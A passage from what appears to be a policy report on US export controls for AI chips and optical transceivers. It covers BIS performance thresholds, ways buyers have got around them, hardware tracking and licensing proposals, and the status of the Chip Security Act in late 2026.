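The next category, optical transceivers, could affect AI directly. These small modules turn electrical signals into light and back, so that servers and switches can exchange data over glass fibre. A large data centre needs millions of them, according to *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha that is openly sceptical of the American security case. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* that the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers, and that Chinese companies make two thirds of the world's supply.

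Chinese optical transceivers had escaped FCC restrictions as of mid-September (Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). On 10 November, the FCC was still considering an import ban (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*). The proposed ban concerns new models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech*), as does the router entry.

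The government says it fears that new Chinese modules could steal data, plant malicious software or interrupt a data centre's service, according to 凤凰网's *微软等科技企业反对限制中国光收发器* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Microsoft, which has 35 American data centres under construction and 134 planned, raised its objections with White House officials in September. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that AI chips that companies have already bought could sit idle for lack of modules to connect them.

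These companies have an obvious interest in cheap parts, but there is some reason to take the warning seriously. Less than eight weeks after the router listing, the FCC was granting exceptions for component shortages. 王 reports that the research firm Cignal AI estimates factories elsewhere would need years to match the output of the leading Chinese suppliers.

The effect of a ban would depend on which modules it covered. Two people told Reuters that the FCC was considering a ban on transceivers that carry 3.2 trillion bits a second. Morgan Stanley expects these to reach volume production in 2028 and wide use in 2029. If the ban covered only that speed and above, it would largely spare the data centres now under construction, and other manufacturers would have perhaps two years to expand. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a narrower bill that would keep Chinese transceivers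 out of sensitive federal systems.

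## What can a buyer change in an AI chip after delivery?

The FCC sorts changes to an approved radio by their effect on what the radio transmits. For an AI chip, the nearest equivalent to approved emissions is the performance score that decides whether an exporter needs a licence. A buyer can defeat the purpose of that score by removing a limit the maker set or by rebuilding the circuit board around the chip. Without changing any chip, the buyer can also link many chips together, move or resell them, rent them out over the internet, or switch them to a different kind of work.

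### How the export rules score a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full definition, which comes down to this:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

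The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The rule uses the maker's best advertised speed but excludes the faster figures that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

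Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or 15,824.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. BIS (2023) added this measure in October 2023 because a buyer could otherwise get round the TPP limit by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A small chip has a low TPP, but its performance density can be as high as a large chip's, so a density limit can still cover it.

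| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres falls outside both categories if its TPP is below 4,800.

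In 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept total processing performance (TPP) as its measure of chips and added memory bandwidth. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, ended the presumption that BIS would refuse every application to export advanced chips to China. BIS now reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of its shipments to American customers.

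The January rule also comes closer to the FCC's laboratory system than anything else in chip policy. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chips' speed, memory and connections. The exporter must explain any change to the specifications since the product's launch. But the laboratory tests the chips before they leave the country, and the rule does not require a second test after they arrive.

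### Limits that owners have removed

A well-known case of owners removing a maker's limit concerns video game cards. In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with software that recognised the calculations for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and roughly halved the card's speed at them. Nvidia wanted miners to stop buying up cards meant for gamers. It said a secure check between the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card), the chip and the firmware would keep the limit in place. The next month Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the restricted cards.

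The limit lasted about fifteen months against people who stood to earn a few dollars a day from each card. It worked by recognising a type of calculation, and a rule that let a chip run AI models but not train them would need to do much the same. Such a rule would probably face much better funded opponents.

Nvidia has been more careful with chips that it slows down to meet export rules. When it introduced the A800 for China in November 2022, with slower connections between chips, it told Reuters that the product "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. No well-documented case has shown a buyer undoing this kind of limit on a data-centre chip, but the concern has some basis. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) notes that designers of commercial chip security do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a company or government that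 owns thousands of chips has both the resources and the access.

### Rebuilt boards

Buyers have already altered boards and memory on a commercial scale. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the October 2023 rules restricted its sale to China. Late that year, photographs from Chinese workshops showed people stripping the cards and moving the chips to new boards with slimmer coolers, which let several cards fit side by side in a server. By 2025 workshops were selling versions with 48 GB of memory, double the original amount, which lets a card hold a larger AI model.

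None of this work changes the card's export score, because TPP does not include memory. A laboratory that measured TPP before and after the rebuild would find no difference, even though the card had become much more useful for AI.

The exemption for chips sold outside the data-centre market has the same problem. The RTX 4080, a smaller gaming card, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8. Those figures would put a data-centre chip in the most powerful category, but the 4080 is exempt because Nvidia sells it for games. BIS reasonably wanted to avoid covering more and more consumer products as they became faster, but the exemption depends on the maker's intentions and ignores the buyer's. Nvidia's driver licence forbids most data-centre use of its gaming cards, but that is a private contract, and a workshop in Shenzhen has little reason to respect it. The FCC faced this problem with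 "10-metre" amateur radios and eventually considered how easily an owner could convert them. An export rule could similarly consider how easily a gaming card can be converted into a server card.

### Combining chips below the threshold

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rules. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its density is about 2.9, under the 3.2 threshold. No row of the table above therefore covers it.

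Three H20s together have a TPP of 7,104, well above the single-chip limit of 4,800, and seven have more than an H100. But BIS explained in 2023 that its main entries for AI chips, and for computers that contain them, are based on the performance of a single chip. A server with eight H20s therefore remains outside those entries, despite a combined TPP of 18,944. The buyer gets more computing power than the single-chip limit was meant to allow, without altering any device.

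Nvidia's specifications allow a closer comparison:

| | One H100 | Seven H20s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 16,576 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 672 GB |
| Memory speed | about 3,350 GB a second | about 28,000 GB a second |
| Connection to other chips | 900 GB a second | 900 GB a second each |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | 2,800 watts |

The sum overstates what the H20s can do together, because chips that share a task need results from each other and may do no arithmetic while they wait. An H20 can read its own memory at 4,000 GB a second but exchanges data with its neighbours at 900, and with chips in other servers far more slowly. If the seven H20s spend more than about 5 per cent of their time waiting, a single H100 working at full speed does more arithmetic. With eight H20s, that limit would rise to about 16 per cent.

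A chip with a much lower TPP can still be faster if it reads memory faster. A model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one the chip must read essentially all the model's parameters from memory. If the parameters take up 70 GB, a single H100 can read them about 48 times a second and a single H20 about 57 times, so the H20 is faster for one user, despite having less than a sixth of the TPP. When a chip serves many users at once, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster.

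The US government responded to this gap in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that the company would need a licence to send China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. The 6,500 GB limit in the January 2026 rule follows the same logic.

The H20's low performance density makes it expensive to use several in place of an H100, but doesn't prevent it. Seven H20s use seven times as much advanced silicon as one H100 and four times as much electricity. A buyer who cannot get H100s may think that worth the expense. BIS accepted in 2023 that a sufficiently well-resourced buyer could train large AI systems on chips from its less powerful category.

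#### A cluster that did this

The first chip rules, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was fast and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but cut its connection speed from 900 to 400 GB a second. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the rules changed a year later.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. The H800's slower connections were meant to make such clusters inefficient, but DeepSeek's engineers described reorganising the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for each other. This is the company's own account, but the cluster clearly worked, since V3 was competitive with leading American models at the time.

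The 2023 revision of the US export controls dropped connection speed as a test and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Nvidia then needed a licence to sell the H800 to China, but it could design the H20 to stay within the new limits.

Some US rules do limit combined computing power. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips for a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. AI training mostly uses shorter numbers than these, and the licence requirement depends on the exporter knowing what the buyer plans to build. A buyer who starts with a few hundred chips can also add more later.

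The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, also set a threshold based on total TPP. According to JD Supra, it required exporters to file a certificate in advance for some exports to close allies if the combined TPP exceeded 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s. Licence applicants must still state the total TPP of what they are shipping, according to regulations on CustomsMobile from August 2026. That total describes the shipment when it leaves, but the buyer later decides how much of it to connect, and to what.

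### New holders and remote users

A buyer can also change who has the chip. Smuggling, which a later section covers, is the obvious way, but a company can get around a rule based on geography without smuggling if it buys through a subsidiary in another country. BIS wrote in 2023 that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips this way and using data centres outside China, and it extended its licence requirement to companies with Chinese parents. Doubt about that requirement lasted into 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May that the requirement applied wherever the subsidiary was, and that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap.

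Renting a chip does not change who owns it. A customer in Shanghai can send data to a server in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result while the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. For years, the export rules did not cover this. BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated the advice in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

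The rule in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

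Unlike the chip thresholds, this one applies to a group of chips and continues to apply after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold counts computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose operators network them to work as one. It also covers a later change of use. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and then starts renting large amounts of capacity to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date to continue.

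The rule separately requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Companies there with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

H20s may fall outside the remote-access rule, which covers chips that meet the thresholds in the table above. The H20's published scores do not meet them. About 5,070 H20s would reach a combined TPP of 12 million, but the rule's wording appears to let a foreign data centre rent out that many to a Chinese company without a licence. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could close this gap by counting every AI chip in the building.

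### From running models to training them

The same chips can run models and train them. In early 2025, DeepSeek described the system behind its public chatbot, which at its busiest used 278 servers with eight H800s each, or 2,224 chips. Each night, when fewer people were asking questions, DeepSeek rescheduled servers to research and training.

That makes it very hard for a regulator to check from outside whether chips permitted only for running models are being used only for that. The November rule already depends on a similar distinction. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. A data centre could buy chips for recommendations and later use them to train a chatbot or fine-tune an existing model. The operator would be breaking the rule, but the rule doesn't give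 BIS a technical way to see what the chips are doing. There is no public case of an operator abusing the exemption, which was less than three weeks old at the start of December.

Better software can have a similar effect even if the owner never modifies the chips. CNAS points out that as AI software improves, developers need fewer and weaker chips to build a model with a given dangerous ability. A cluster that was harmless on delivery can become capable of more with a software download, without any change in its chips' TPP.

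Firmware locks and tamper-resistant boards could therefore deal with only some of these changes. They might have stopped the rebuilt RTX 4090s, and a stronger lock might have held back the Ethereum miners. They would not have affected DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, the Chinese companies renting servers abroad, or a seven-chip substitute for an H100, because none of these involved modified chips.

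## What could AI chips be required to contain before sale?

Most proposals call for chips that can prove their identity and show which firmware they are running, because smugglers rarely need to alter a chip. A few go further and call for chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Both ideas use a small set of security components, most of which are already in phones, payment terminals and servers.

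### The components

The requirements would start with a secret key in each chip. Cryptographic keys often come in pairs, with a private key that one device holds and a public key that anyone may have. The device signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. The maker gives each chip its own private key during manufacture, usually by blowing microscopic fuses in the silicon, and keeps a list of the matching public keys. Unlike an FCC ID, which anyone can copy, the key identifies one chip and, if the design works, never leaves it.

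The next component is secure boot. When a chip starts up, it runs a short program that the factory fixed permanently in its memory. That program checks that the maker signed the next piece of software before running it, and that piece checks the one after. If an owner alters the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip does not load it.

The permanent program is the weak point because nobody can correct it after sale. In 2018 security researchers published a flaw in the start-up program of the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let owners run any software they liked. Later chips had a fix, but millions of consoles had already been sold with the flaw.

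A signature proves who issued the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. Nvidia once accidentally published a genuine driver without its cryptocurrency-mining limit, and an old version with a known security hole is also genuine. Chips therefore need rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and makes the chip reject anything older than the last safe version. The maker must also guard its signing keys. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and demanded that it remove the mining limit from its gaming cards. Criminals soon used stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malicious software.

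Remote attestation combines these parts so that a data centre can show an auditor that a chip is running approved firmware. The auditor sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes completely if even one bit of the firmware changes, and signs the fingerprint and the random number together. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's list and compares the fingerprint with the approved one. Because the random number is new each time, the data centre cannot replay an old answer. The answer does not reveal the chip's location, which needs a separate check covered in the next section.

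All of this can fail if the owner can get at the circuits. Tamper-resistant packaging makes physical access difficult. The security modules that banks use, for example, can wrap their circuits in a fine wire mesh and erase their keys if someone cuts it. Tamper-evident packaging only leaves marks that an intruder cannot hide, so it works only if someone inspects it. Both are harder to build around an AI chip than around a bank's module, because the enclosure has to let out the chip's heat, up to 700 watts for an H100, without leaving a way in.

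Nvidia's H100 already has most of these components:

| Component | In the H100 |
|---|---|
| Secret key unique to each chip | Yes |
| Secure boot | Yes |
| Signed firmware | Yes, apparently with rollback protection |
| Remote attestation | Yes, as part of an optional mode that protects customers' data |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-resistant packaging | No dedicated protection |

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips keep these features and can also encrypt the connections between chips, but they are still vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's main processor and its memory, and extracted the key that the processor uses for attestation. They then used the key to defeat Nvidia's protected mode, which relies on that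 processor. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a smuggler would have.

### Three proposals

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes that every high-performance data-centre chip contain a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date and, where the rules require an operating licence, that the chip has a current one. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working, so owners would have to install security fixes. By contrast, the FCC's October 2025 clarification briefly made security fixes unlawful for the routers the agency was most worried about.

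CNAS wanted to introduce this in stages. Chipmakers could soon add a simple licence to exported chips through a firmware update, then make chips tamper-evident, and later try to make them tamper-proof. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of serious work. It suggested that the government encourage them by promising better access to export markets for chips with the right features, and by offering a public prize for finding security holes in existing chips.

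RAND, a research organisation, published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in the same month. BIS had asked the public whether technical limits could make a chip safe enough to exempt from some export restrictions, and the paper examined two such limits. The first, offline licensing, works much like CNAS's operating licence. The second, the fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. A buyer could use a server normally but could not join hundreds of servers into a training cluster.

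The fixed set is the only one of these ideas aimed directly at buyers who combine chips below the threshold. Its weakness is that every chip still needs some ordinary connection to the outside world. DeepSeek's engineers got good results from chips whose connections Nvidia had deliberately slowed. A fixed set would therefore have to restrict the ordinary connection too, which would inconvenience honest customers.

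The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A flexHEG adds a small guarantee processor, which monitors how an AI chip is used and checks this against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of building one, from new firmware for existing chips to retrofitted hardware and entirely new chips. Its main design, the interlock, gives the guarantee processor direct access to the data moving in and out of the AI chip.

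Two rival governments could use guarantee processors to enforce an agreement limiting the size of training runs. Each side's processors would count the computation and block any past the limit, without either side having to show the other its models. The design would be open so that both could inspect it.

A flexHEG could restrict the kind of work a chip does, while an operating licence only controls whether the chip can work at all. This would help with chips permitted only for running models, which an owner can quickly switch to training. But the guarantee processor would have to distinguish one kind of AI work from another, which is harder than detecting cryptocurrency mining, the task at which Nvidia's mining limit failed.

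### How a licence that expires would work

The details vary, but an offline licence would go roughly like this:

1. In the factory, the maker stores the licence issuer's public key in the chip, so that the chip can recognise a genuine licence. The issuer could be the maker or a regulator.
2. When the chip's allowance is running low, it produces a request with its serial number and a fresh random number.
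3. The owner sends the request to the issuer. A memory stick will do, so the chip itself never has to be online.
4. The issuer looks up the chip. It might check that the registered owner still has it, and that the owner passed the last inspection.
5. If all is well, the issuer signs a licence for that serial number and that random number, with a set allowance of use, say 90 days' worth.
6. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then adds the allowance. The licence is useless on any other chip, and the owner cannot use it twice, because the next request will have a different random number.
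7. The chip counts down as it works. At zero it stops, or slows to a crawl, until a new licence arrives.

Designers may prefer to count the work a chip does instead of days, because an owner could turn a clock back. The chip then needs protected memory that keeps the count when the power is off. In a 2024 paper on firmware-only licensing, Petrie argued that a chip needs this memory, signed firmware and rollback protection, and that public documents suggest the H100 has all three. If so, chipmakers could add licensing to existing designs within about a year. Owners of chips already sold could decline the update, and Petrie accepted that someone with the right equipment could still attack the hardware.

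The shorter a chip's licence, the less use a smuggler gets from it. Suppose a chip has a useful life of five years and a 90-day licence, and the issuer refuses to renew the licence once the chip is smuggled. On average the smuggler gets 45 days of use, about 2.5 per cent of the chip's life. With a one-year licence, the average is six months, or 10 per cent. Few people would pay full price for either. But a large training run takes weeks or months, so a buyer with several thousand freshly licensed chips could still finish one. A 30-day licence would make that much harder.

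A short licence also makes honest owners more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer's computers fail, chips start to shut down as their licences expire. The 6 GHz Wi-Fi database has a grace period for the same reason, and a chip licence could allow early renewal. If owners could renew a 90-day licence a month ahead, an outage of less than a month would not shut down the chips of an owner who renews as early as possible.

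The arithmetic holds only if the issuer finds out about the smuggling, which is the hard part. The Malaysian shell company in the introduction could have collected requests from chips in China, submitted them as its own and sent the licences back. Nothing in the seven steps would reveal this. CNAS acknowledged that its scheme would need some physical inspections and a way to track who owns each chip. Licences are a way to punish diversion once someone has detected it, but they help only modestly with detection.

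### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering something much milder. In 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to track chips after export and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced on 15 May (Reuters, 2025), is about tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* noted that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. The draft left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

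The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. On 28 June Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the bill, offered similar language as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the clearest description of the scheme, though negotiators may have changed the text since.

Any covered chip that a company exports, or moves between or within foreign countries, would need a chip security mechanism. This is anything that allows "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that the Commerce Secretary adds. Four kinds would count:

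- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular attestations from a US-headquartered company or one of its subsidiaries, or from another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- location checks by timed signals to a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

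An attestation here is a company's own confirmation, not the cryptographic kind described above. A US company can give one only if it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud provider with data centres abroad could therefore comply without changing its chips, and so could a foreign buyer that agreed to audits. This means the Act might not require an AI chip to contain anything new. It also does not direct Commerce to demand location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

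| Time after the Act becomes law | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| One year | Issue the final rule and apply the requirement |
| Two years, then yearly for three more years | Assess stronger mechanisms, including protection against tampering |
| Up to two years after each assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it thinks them appropriate |

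If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the basic duty would start by the end of 2027, but Commerce could still be adding stronger mechanisms in 2033. The assessments must cover each method's cost, its effect on performance, the risk of new security holes, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. An estimate of that last cost would be very useful, because a smuggler would compare it with the price of a chip.

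Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, whereas the FCC's approval files for most radios cover only models. Companies might have to report any evidence of tampering, and any chip whose mechanism still could not confirm its status after a reasonable time for repairs. Commerce could waive the requirements if they put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign chips that don't have to meet them, but it would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

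Gaming cards are exempt because the text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. This rule would not cover the rebuilt RTX 4090s from Chinese workshops either.

The Act states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.) This does not ban Commerce from requiring such a mechanism, and the next lines leave its other export powers as they are. Commerce would have no duty under the Act to impose CNAS's expiring licence, but the Act would not settle whether existing export law allows it to do so.

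#### Where the bill stands

The Act has been tied to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from congressional leaders to attach the Act and two other chip bills, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of the other bills would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

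The text of the defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported the next day that the bill takes language from all three. It was not yet law, and the final chip provisions may differ from the June version.

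### Is the technology ready?

Supporters say that most of what the Act needs already exists. Foster told Reuters this in 2025, and independent engineers whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants a tag on any chip that leaves the United States. There is conservative support too. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States has no idea where its most important chips go, and points to demonstrations of location checks on H100s.

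The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Trade associations also argued that the technology needed testing at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a Catch-22, because companies that oppose deploying the technology can always say that nobody has tested it at scale.

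The supporters have the stronger argument, mainly because the bill has changed. "Infeasible" may fairly describe a device that must resist a determined government, but it is hard to apply to an inventory, which the Act would accept. The association is right that a working prototype on a few H100s does not show how often a check would fail among a million chips. If one check in a thousand wrongly reported a chip as missing, monthly checks on a million chips would produce a thousand false alarms each month. The bill partly addresses this by allowing time for repairs, but CNAS's advice to begin with shipments to high-risk places is a better answer.

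Nvidia, a member of the association, has changed its position considerably. Foster says its representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America. The claim rests on Foster's memory of the conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. However, the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop".

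On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (often called neoclouds) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. By then the software covered more than 100,000 of the millions of chips Nvidia has sold. In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, and that Bloomberg's reporters saw it as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Not all senators were convinced. At the hearing, Jim Banks, a Republican, reminded Huang how hard Nvidia had lobbied against one of Banks's earlier chip bills.

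Nvidia's requirement applies by contract to one class of customer, and Nvidia could drop it. The requirement still weakens the argument that such checks are impossible, since the largest chipmaker now imposes one.

Others think the Act requires too little. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. A company that knows the date can move things around before the auditors arrive, much as the Malaysian smuggler prepared for an inspection. Rehman is also right that the deadlines have become longer since the bill was introduced, though they are upper limits and Commerce could act sooner.

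### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia's strongest public objection is to remote shutdown. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, says that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have" kill switches. He lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars among the equipment that contains the chips. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

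Security engineers have long worried about any secret or privileged way into a device, because criminals and foreign spies will look for it too. A kill switch concentrates the risk in whoever holds the keys, and the hacking group Lapsus$ has already stolen signing certificates from Nvidia. A mistake could also disable many chips without any attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours.

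CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* says Reber cites the Clipper chip as a cautionary tale. The chip attached a field to each message so that officials could recover the encryption key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking that field. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. This took less than an hour because there were only 65,536 possible checksums, and it made the government's access useless against anyone who did it. A weak chip licence could fail in the same way, burdening honest owners while smugglers got round it.

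Reber's argument is much stronger against some proposals than others. CNAS wanted operating licences mainly on data-centre chips under export control, which would not affect most hospital scanners, and it opposed secret monitoring and insecure back doors. A location check that fails may reveal where a company keeps its chips, which is embarrassing and sometimes dangerous, while a shutdown mechanism that fails could stop a data centre. In its post, Nvidia conflates the two to some extent, but its later Fleet Intelligence announcement suggests that the company sees a difference.

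China's government has treated tracking features and back doors as one threat. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume in the summer of 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had back doors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports. The agency mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that any back door existed, and no public evidence has shown one.

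Beijing had its own reasons to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, so its suspicion is weak evidence about the H20. But the worry has some basis, because a buyer cannot easily inspect billions of transistors, and a chip whose seller is legally bound to report on it is less attractive than one whose seller has no such duty. The open design of a flexHEG would help, because foreign engineers could study it, but they would still need some way to check that the factory had followed the design.

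This mattered more when Nvidia expected large sales to China. By December 2026 it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter, according to Faisal. The customers whose trust is now at stake are mostly in places such as Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf. They may accept tracking in exchange for the best chips, particularly if the Act's reports lead Commerce to relax export limits for chips with tracking. They would find it much harder to accept a switch in Washington that could turn off their data centres.

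### How this compares with the duty on Wi-Fi makers

Like the FCC's 2014 rule for 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment, the Chip Security Act would require a result, reliable verification, and accept several methods of achieving it. This avoids writing one year's technology into law. The FCC let manufacturers choose the method, while Congress would leave the choice to Commerce, which could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies or let exporters decide.

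A Wi-Fi maker has to prevent misuse, whereas a chip exporter would only have to make it detectable. A check that only reports can fail without disabling the chip, so Commerce could begin with imperfect methods and improve them. But the Act also does not disable a diverted chip, so someone still has to act on the report, in a country where American officials may have little power.

The June text includes some language protecting a chip's functionality and cybersecurity, but it does not mention an owner's freedom to repair the chip or run independent software on it. A similar gap led to the router firmware dispute.

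A Wi-Fi maker must also describe its protection to a certification body before sale. The June text has no equivalent step in which an outside laboratory tries to defeat a chip's mechanism. The laboratories that already test samples of chips bound for China could load altered firmware, replay an old attestation and try an expired licence, then report the results.

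## How could AI chips be checked once they are in use?

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose how to verify that exported chips have not been diverted. Few people now deny that some check is necessary. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew rich without ever having to know where its chips ended up.

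### The evidence of smuggling

In the March 2026 case over $2.5 billion of servers, prosecutors say the accused used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector, according to Choudhury (2026) in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. By contrast, the Malaysian smuggler described in the introduction kept real chips on the premises until an inspection could take place.

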